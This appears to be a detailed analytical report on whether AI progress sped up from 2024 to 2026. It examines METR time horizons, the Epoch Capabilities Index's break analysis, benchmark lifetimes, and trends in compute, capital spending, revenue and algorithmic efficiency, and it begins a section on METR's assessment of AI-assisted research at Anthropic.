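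If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, all horizons double and the trend line moves up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. If the true time is proportional to *t*^*a*, where *t* is the recorded time, the logarithm of the horizon rises *a* times as fast, so the doubling time is the measured one divided by *a*. With *a* = 0.8, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

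Critics also object to the 50% threshold, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure mostly reflects how poorly a logistic curve fits rare failures on easy tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but it depends heavily on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives can double it for recent models, while lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The choice of threshold may matter little for whether progress is accelerating. METR found that a version of its statistical model with the same slope (β) for every AI system best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. If the slope is the same for all systems, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate.

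The narrow range of tasks is harder to defend. METR deliberately focused on software, choosing tasks that reflect what an AI system would need to assist in AI research. But this leaves out kinds of work in which human time is a bad guide to difficulty. Some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds are too hard for AI models, while other tasks would take a person a very long time and a model almost none. Even within AI research, success rates vary by the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

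The UK AI Security Institute separately tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that recent models were above the institute's earlier trend. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks alone produced the faster pace. But a computer can check success in cybersecurity, as it can in programming, so the acceleration may not extend to fields where it can't. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own findings of acceleration, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

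Lee objects more broadly that METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, whereas real work depends on other people and tasks, and its goals may change. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this objection, predicting that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month, but only if their results carried over to real-world software work.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that the horizon levels measured on benchmarks do not carry over to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Naam calculates 80% horizons of 9 minutes for research tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By comparison, Mythos Preview's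 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours.

METR's explanation accounts for some of this gap. Its timings come from generally skilled people, and a specialist who already knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. An AI system that replaces four hours of a generalist's work may therefore replace as little as 24 minutes of a specialist's. Naam puts the full gap between benchmark-based estimates and real tasks at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, so a factor of three or four remains even if specialists are ten times faster.

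If horizons on real work and on METR's tasks differ by a constant factor, they double at the same rate, so the growth of horizons on real work is a better test of acceleration than their level. OpenAI's March and October success rates on research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough estimate of that growth. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks but faster than METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. The estimate is weak because each curve is based on only two points. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

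## Combined benchmark scores and the faster pace since 2024

METR's time horizons come from one suite of mostly software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, ranging from mathematics and programming to board games and creative writing, so it can help show whether the faster pace is limited to METR's tasks. The top ECI score has also risen faster since 2024, although the size of the change depends a lot on where the comparison starts.

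### How the index joins different tests

Two models that have taken different tests cannot be compared by their percentages, since one test may be much harder. Epoch AI describes its solution by analogy with chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. The index gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the expected score *s*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

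*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Benchmarks of equal difficulty can still differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

Suppose Model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 60%, while Model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 65%. Rearranging the formula gives *C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α. Model A's ability is then 145.4 + 0.405/0.08, or about 150.5, and Model B's is 145.4 + 0.619/0.21, or about 148.3. Model B has the higher percentage but the lower ability, because a small gain in ability raises the ARC-AGI score much more than the WeirdML score.

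This example takes the difficulties and slopes as known. In practice they come from the scores of other models that were given both tests, or that link the two through other tests. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability.

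Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and notes that the scale has no maximum. For the reasons Lewis gives, equal steps on the scale may not represent equal amounts of capability. But the fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force scores to rise over time or to rise faster after a certain date.

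A single number also hides differences between models. In the data for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models did better than their ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's models did the opposite. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is excellent in its own field. Overall, though, the predictions were fairly good, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The ability scores also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

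### Testing for a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks at the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It compares one straight line through their scores with two lines that meet at a break. Of the 5,000 break dates Epoch AI tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

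Two joined lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they have more parameters, the numbers that a fit can adjust. A single line has two parameters, and two joined lines have four: a starting height, two slopes and the date of the break. To allow for this, statisticians add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of the fit's error. Epoch AI used two common versions of the penalty, and a lower total is better in both.

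| Criterion | Penalty per parameter | One line | Two lines | Evidence ratio for a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike (AIC) | 2 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 13.5 |
| Bayesian (BIC) | 2.8 (the natural logarithm of 17) | 50.4 | 47.0 | 5.7 |

The closer fit of the two lines improves the Akaike score by 9.2 points, and the penalty for their two additional parameters takes away 4, leaving an advantage of 5.2. This is good but not overwhelming evidence of a break. It probably overstates the advantage slightly, because the penalty treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, while picking the best of 5,000 dates gives the two lines more chances to fit noise.

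Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so it seems fairly certain that the pace increased. The date of the break is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

The results in the original paper are a reason for some caution. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the pace rising by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. When they ran their method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which researchers should then check against other evidence.

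### Moving the first model or the break

The table below uses the scores Epoch AI published with its analysis to check roughly how much the answer depends on the dates chosen. It divides the points gained between record-setting models by the time between their releases. The final model is always Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

| First model | Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
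|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 17.2 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Gopher | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9.9 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | o1-mini (September 2024) | 11.7 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 4.2 | 16.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 | 16.6 | 12 |

With the break at GPT-4 Turbo, the speed-up ranges from 1.7-fold to 12-fold, depending only on which model the comparison starts with. Moving the break to GPT-4 turns the speed-up into a slowdown. These comparisons are cruder than fitted lines, which use every record-setting model, but they show why the result is sensitive to the choice of models. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that it led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Starting from its unusually high score therefore makes the pace before the break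 look very slow.

The oldest scores are the least certain. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher runs from 82 to 110, because few of today's benchmarks have results for it. Epoch AI reports that dropping the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, and on these figures doing so makes the speed-up larger. The pace since spring 2024, roughly 15 points a year, is much better established than the earlier pace. "Nearly twice as fast" is a reasonable summary of the fitted lines, but part of the increase is a recovery from the lull after GPT-4.

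### Whether reasoning models caused it

Epoch AI later analyzed reasoning models separately from other models, using scores from 1 September 2026. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, the top score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in METR's data seems to start in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning fit that trend. The ECI break in April also came before o1-preview.

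Some of the mismatch may come from the method, which fits two joined lines and so cannot show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain, the steeper line would have to start before they arrived to reach their scores. But models without reasoning also sped up in 2024. By Epoch AI's later scores, the best of them gained 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. That later pace is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. The average of 6 points a year for models without reasoning combines the slow period with the fast one, so comparing it with 14 exaggerates how much reasoning added to the pace. Reasoning models probably did raise the level of scores, since o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 scored only 137.6 two months later.

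### Four measures compared

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI also found a faster pace in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests, so the break is less likely to be a quirk of how one index was built. The mathematics index pools results on individual questions from several sources, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school mathematics contest. It uses much the same formula as the ECI but assigns a difficulty to each question instead of each benchmark.

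The study compared eight candidate curves by how well they predicted models that were not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits random variation in the past data, because such a curve tends to predict badly.

For the three measures that sped up, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, and the broad conclusion held in all of them. One kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another corrected for companies now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

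On the fourth measure, built from WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks that limit attempts and tools as tightly as WeirdML V2 does. If that is right, and the earlier data covers a long enough period to reveal a change of pace, progress sped up most in the kind of work models were trained to do.

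The study cannot isolate the cause of the 2024 acceleration because developers made several changes within a few months. They began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and they built models that write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes. All three measures are weighted towards mathematics and programming, so the acceleration is best read as a finding about tasks whose answers can be checked.

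### How long a hard benchmark lasts

A benchmark is most useful while the leading models score between, say, 20% and 80%. Under the formula, a model's ability must rise by 2 ln 4/α, or about 2.77/α, points to move from the bottom of that range to the top. Dividing that gain by the rate at which the leading models' ability rises gives the benchmark's useful life.

| Benchmark | Width of the 20–80% range | Useful life at 6 points a year | Useful life at 14 points a year |
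|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 35 points | 5.8 years | 2.5 years |
| ARC-AGI | 13 points | 2.2 years | 11 months |

ARC-AGI dates from November 2019. On Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, the best models became capable of scoring 20% in October 2024 and 80% in September 2025. By this estimate, the test was too hard to distinguish the leading models well for almost five years, then distinguished them well for less than one year. These are predicted scores, and results for particular models will differ.

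Benchmarks can saturate quickly even when AI progress isn't accelerating. A steep benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a short time even if the frontier advances at a constant pace. If test writers produce more tests like ARC-AGI and fewer like WeirdML, benchmarks will be solved in quicker succession without models improving any faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives this as a reason to estimate benchmarks' difficulty and slope before drawing conclusions from a run of solved tests.

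It is also hard to predict how long a new test will last. Ho and colleagues estimated that FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in that benchmark, is much harder than most other tests, but they thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had scored well on them, so most of the data came from the flat bottom of the curve, where models of quite different ability all score close to zero. Such a test can be solved sooner than its estimated difficulty suggests.

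Changes to a test make before-and-after comparisons less reliable. If one answer in ten is wrong in the official key, a perfect model scores 90%, and correcting the key adds 10 percentage points without any improvement in the model. Backlist reports extensive corrections to FrontierMath in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The difference between an early Tier 4 score on the old problems and a later one on the corrected set is therefore not a clean measure of progress. Researchers would need to rerun the old model on the corrected set.

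The harness, meaning the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, can matter just as much. Suppose a better harness raises a model's ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%. Under the formula, that is equivalent to raising the model's ability from 145 to 150, or about four months of frontier progress at the recent pace. The ECI is vulnerable to this problem because many of its scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one harness, but not the effect of harnesses generally improving over time.

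### Training towards the tests

AI companies know which benchmarks people watch and train their models on similar work, so scores may rise faster than ability at anything else. This is a strong objection to reading the ECI as a measure of general capability, but a weaker one to the finding of acceleration. If developers had always trained towards tests with the same intensity, scores would be too high throughout, but they would not necessarily have started rising faster in 2024. To cause that change, this training must have become much more effective at about that time.

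They did, since heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began then. The gains on those tasks are real, and a model that has become much better at programming is more useful to a programmer whatever the reason. How far the gains carry over to other tasks is uncertain. The straight-line trend on WeirdML V2 suggests that they carry over imperfectly even to another kind of programming. In July 2026, Epoch AI also introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. A weak result from one date cannot show how fast models are improving, but this one shows that a high ECI score does not guarantee the ability to learn from experience.

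New tests offer some protection, because developers have had less time to train for them. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index that same month. Its earlier additions to the wider set of benchmarks it tracks included tests of forecasting and research-level physics. If frontier scores keep rising as quickly while such tests make up more of the index, training towards familiar benchmarks will become a less convincing explanation for the faster pace.

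### A steady pace through 2026

Publicly released models show no further acceleration on the ECI after the change in 2024. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5's score of 162.5 was within a point of the trend line. No public model had beaten that score by mid-August, but Claude Opus 5, released in late July with a score of 161.6, was still inside the range Epoch AI expected for the next record.

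This record fits a single change to a faster, steady pace better than a pace that keeps rising, at least on the ECI's scale. The record excludes models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's internal index includes some of those models and points to a more recent speed-up, which public scores would reflect only after the models came out. Epoch AI's trend reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for a new record. A public model scoring well above 175 at that date would be evidence that the pace had risen again.

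## Growth in computing power, spending and efficiency

Developers have used about five times more computing power each year since 2020 to train frontier language models, and Epoch AI describes the whole period with a single growth rate. Growth in training compute therefore cannot by itself explain why scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise faster in spring 2024. Since then, capital spending has grown faster, while growth in chip sales has slowed. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ too widely to show whether its growth has sped up or slowed.

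### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, reports that training compute doubles every 5.2 months and has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. The 90% interval for the yearly growth factor is 4 to 6. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025, and there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. If the record for training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would be about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in December 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check this. The trend is well supported for 2020 to early 2025, but it is weak evidence about whether growth has changed since.

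Outsiders have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence such as price. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview costs about five times more than earlier models and infers that it is about five times larger. That would mean 5 times the pretraining compute on the same amount of text, or 25 times if Anthropic also used five times as much text. The price may also reflect a shortage of chips, so it is weak evidence of how much compute the training run used.

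A better model doesn't always take more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier, yet it scores about 12 points higher on the ECI. The likely reason is that OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mostly by enlarging pretraining, and then found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave more improvement for the compute used. Attempts at a problem take less compute on a smaller model, and experiments finish sooner.

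### Chips, data centres and electricity

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips.

| End of year | Capacity (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents (estimate) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
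| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 1.1 |

Each year, OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled and its computing power roughly quadrupled. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. These figures show no sign of acceleration, but three data points are too few to establish a trend.

Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so buyers must have raised their spending by about 70% a year (2.5/1.49 ≈ 1.7). Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

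OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's total because OpenAI started with a small share. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

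The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, nearly as much as OpenAI had in total a year earlier. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the capacity of the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year. Unless someone builds a larger site sooner, developers who want to keep increasing training compute fivefold each year will have to train for longer or across several sites.

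The largest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. A site running at one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably working worldwide at the end of 2025, and at OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 18 gigawatts. This rough estimate is probably too low, since many of those chips were older and less efficient than OpenAI's.

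### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that AI developers rent. Together they made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025. By April, their planned capital spending for 2026 had reached about $725 billion, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech Posts AI-Fueled Beats as Capex Plans Swell to $725 Billion*. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX*, using the companies' forecasts, that the planned total was $720–740 billion by late October.

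His figures also imply spending of about $250 billion in 2024, so the four companies' investment grew by about 64% in 2025 and should grow by about 78% in 2026. That would be a modest acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

These totals overstate spending on AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other parts of the company. The totals also do not measure computing power directly. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went into data centres, which may last for decades, and 65% into servers and networking equipment. When a company builds data centres before its chips arrive, its spending rises before its computing power does.

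### The revenue that has to pay for it

The developers' revenue is still small compared with these investments. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on audited accounts that a journalist obtained. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.59 billion, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The four investing companies can also earn back their money from other cloud customers and advertising, and can do so over several years.

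Revenue growth sped up and then slowed. By Todd's count, which excludes Google's Gemini, frontier developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. These figures were unaudited and rest largely on what companies and reporters disclosed about current sales.

Anthropic's later results offer a test of whether that burst would last. The 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited, because American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a listing document but not of the interim ones. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, including roughly $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and about $17 billion in the third quarter. Revenue multiplied by about 2.4 from the first quarter to the second, a pace that would bring 33-fold growth over a year. From the second quarter to the third it multiplied by about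 1.5, equivalent to between four and five times a year. That is near OpenAI's usual three to four times a year, and well below the tenfold that Todd had set as the sign of a lasting acceleration.

A chip shortage may have held sales back, so the slower quarter does not necessarily mean weaker demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter.

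Anthropic's spending on computing is accelerating while its revenue growth slows. In the first half of 2026 it spent 3.8 times as much on compute and infrastructure as a year earlier. Its nine-month total, up 329%, implies that it spent about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, nearly five times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. Higher chip rents account for part of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. On these figures, it fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter.

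### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much

One common way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to divide the yearly rise in scores between it and training compute:

points gained per year = *k* × (log₁₀ *c* + log₁₀ *e*)

Here *c* is the yearly growth factor of training compute, *e* is that of efficiency, and *k* is how many ECI points a tenfold increase in compute would add if methods stayed the same. The ECI frontier is rising by 14 points a year and compute is growing fivefold a year, so the implied value of *e* depends on *k*.

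| Points from ten times the compute (*k*) | Implied yearly growth in efficiency (*e*) |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | 3 times |
| 9.5 | 6 times |
| 7.0 | 20 times |
| 5.65 | 60 times |

Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, and roughly halving *k* is enough to span that range. To measure *k* well, researchers would need frontier models that differ only in size, and companies seldom publish such families. Errors in the compute figures also directly change the result. If training compute has recently grown threefold a year instead of fivefold, the figure in the first row of the table becomes 5 times.

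Researchers also mean different things by efficiency. Estimates near 3 come from studies of how well models predict text, which depends mostly on pretraining. Estimates near 60 come from how quickly smaller, later models match an old frontier score. Developers who are catching up can distil a stronger model, which those at the frontier cannot do. The high estimates are therefore a good guide to how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, but not to how fast the frontier advances.

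Some efficiency improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The measured gain therefore depends on the size of the runs researchers compare, and no single yearly rate of efficiency gain is right for every developer.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of 20, so nobody could detect a rise from 3 to 6 times a year by comparing different studies. A researcher would have to apply the same method to the periods before and after the rise, with enough models in each.

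### What faster efficiency does to effective compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute, their product, grows 15-fold. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, effective compute would grow 30-fold. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so their yearly gains would be only about 26% larger, because log 30 is 1.26 times log 15.

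| Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Doubling time | Logarithmic growth, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 1.00 |
| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 2.4 months | 1.26 |
| 5 times | 45 times | 225 times | 1.5 months | 2.00 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 4.1 months | 0.74 |

If the ECI followed this rule exactly, raising the efficiency factor from 3 to 6 would increase its pace from 14 points a year to about 17.6. Doubling the pace would require an efficiency factor of 45. Under the same rule, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by only about a quarter.

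By the same arithmetic, the break of 2024 is hard to explain. In Epoch AI's fit, the ECI frontier rose 1.87 times as fast after the break as before it. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 157-fold a year afterwards (15 to the power 1.87). With training compute still growing fivefold a year, efficiency growth would have had to jump from threefold to about 31-fold a year.

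Better pretraining methods seem unlikely to explain the jump in measured efficiency. Reinforcement learning and longer answers may have raised scores in ways that the formula wrongly counts as efficiency, or newer benchmarks may have made each tenfold increase worth more points. The jump is also smaller after allowing for the lull that followed GPT-4. METR found that compute does not explain Anthropic's more recent acceleration either.

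### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and answering

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and then learns from them. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, and learning takes about six, the same as in pretraining. Section 1's example model, with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. If its developer then has it attempt a million problems 64 times each, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, that adds about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 43% of the pretraining total.

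A developer that starts with little reinforcement learning can increase it tenfold several times without raising the total cost much. In the example, one more tenfold increase would make reinforcement learning cost four times as much as pretraining. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. A switch to reinforcement learning can therefore produce a period of unusually fast progress even when total compute continues on its previous trend.

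Answering questions also uses compute. A 10,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, 20 times as many as a 500-token answer. A billion such answers would use more compute than pretraining did. Figures for training compute exclude this, so they increasingly understate the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score.

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving customers has fallen. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that it was at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. By its estimate, spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion over the same period. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that spending between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. It also had more demand than it could serve, so the customers' share might have been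 larger with more chips.

### Limits on supply and finance

AI companies are already short of working chips. The price of renting them had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Each AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory. Three manufacturers make nearly all of this memory, so a shortage of it can delay finished chips even when factories could make more processors.

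Power limits where and how soon companies can use their chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and grid connections can add to the wait. In June 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In an earlier study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each of the limits on compute, power and data up to 2030.

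Finance became a more pressing limit in autumn 2026. In the first nine months of the year, the four large investors spent $496.7 billion, nearly as much as the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Their investment had grown by 93% in a year, while the cash they generated had grown by 24%. To keep increasing investment at anything like this rate, they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or issue new shares.

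Investors were uneasy about that. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after their third-quarter results, as Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) recounts, and Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion from shareholders and Meta $95 billion. But developers could still raise money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic will need the money, because its five largest compute deals alone would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, and its third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year.

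Bank of America forecasts that the large data-centre companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and have a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Even if the forecast covers only the same four companies, their investment would grow by about 59%, more slowly than in 2026. SpaceX plans a much steeper rise, from $88.1 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

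Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but this growth is also limited, because a developer who starts earlier has to use older chips and methods. Suppose the amount of training a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of *g* a year. A run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount of training proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year and efficiency growing 3 times, *g* is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months.

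Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of training runs at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If developers did nothing to compensate, the growth of training compute would then slow from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

The leading developers also cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, around 2030. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base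 of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Reaching these limits would slow the growth of compute but not stop it. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, tripled in 2025. If sales had then stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still have grown by about two thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027, before subtracting chips that wore out.

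## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. METR also concluded that most of the increase now probably comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic let METR see far more than the public can, which gives these conclusions some weight, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

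### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon hold that progress back. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

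According to extracts that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, staff numbers, the volume of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of topics, which left out the most sensitive ones.

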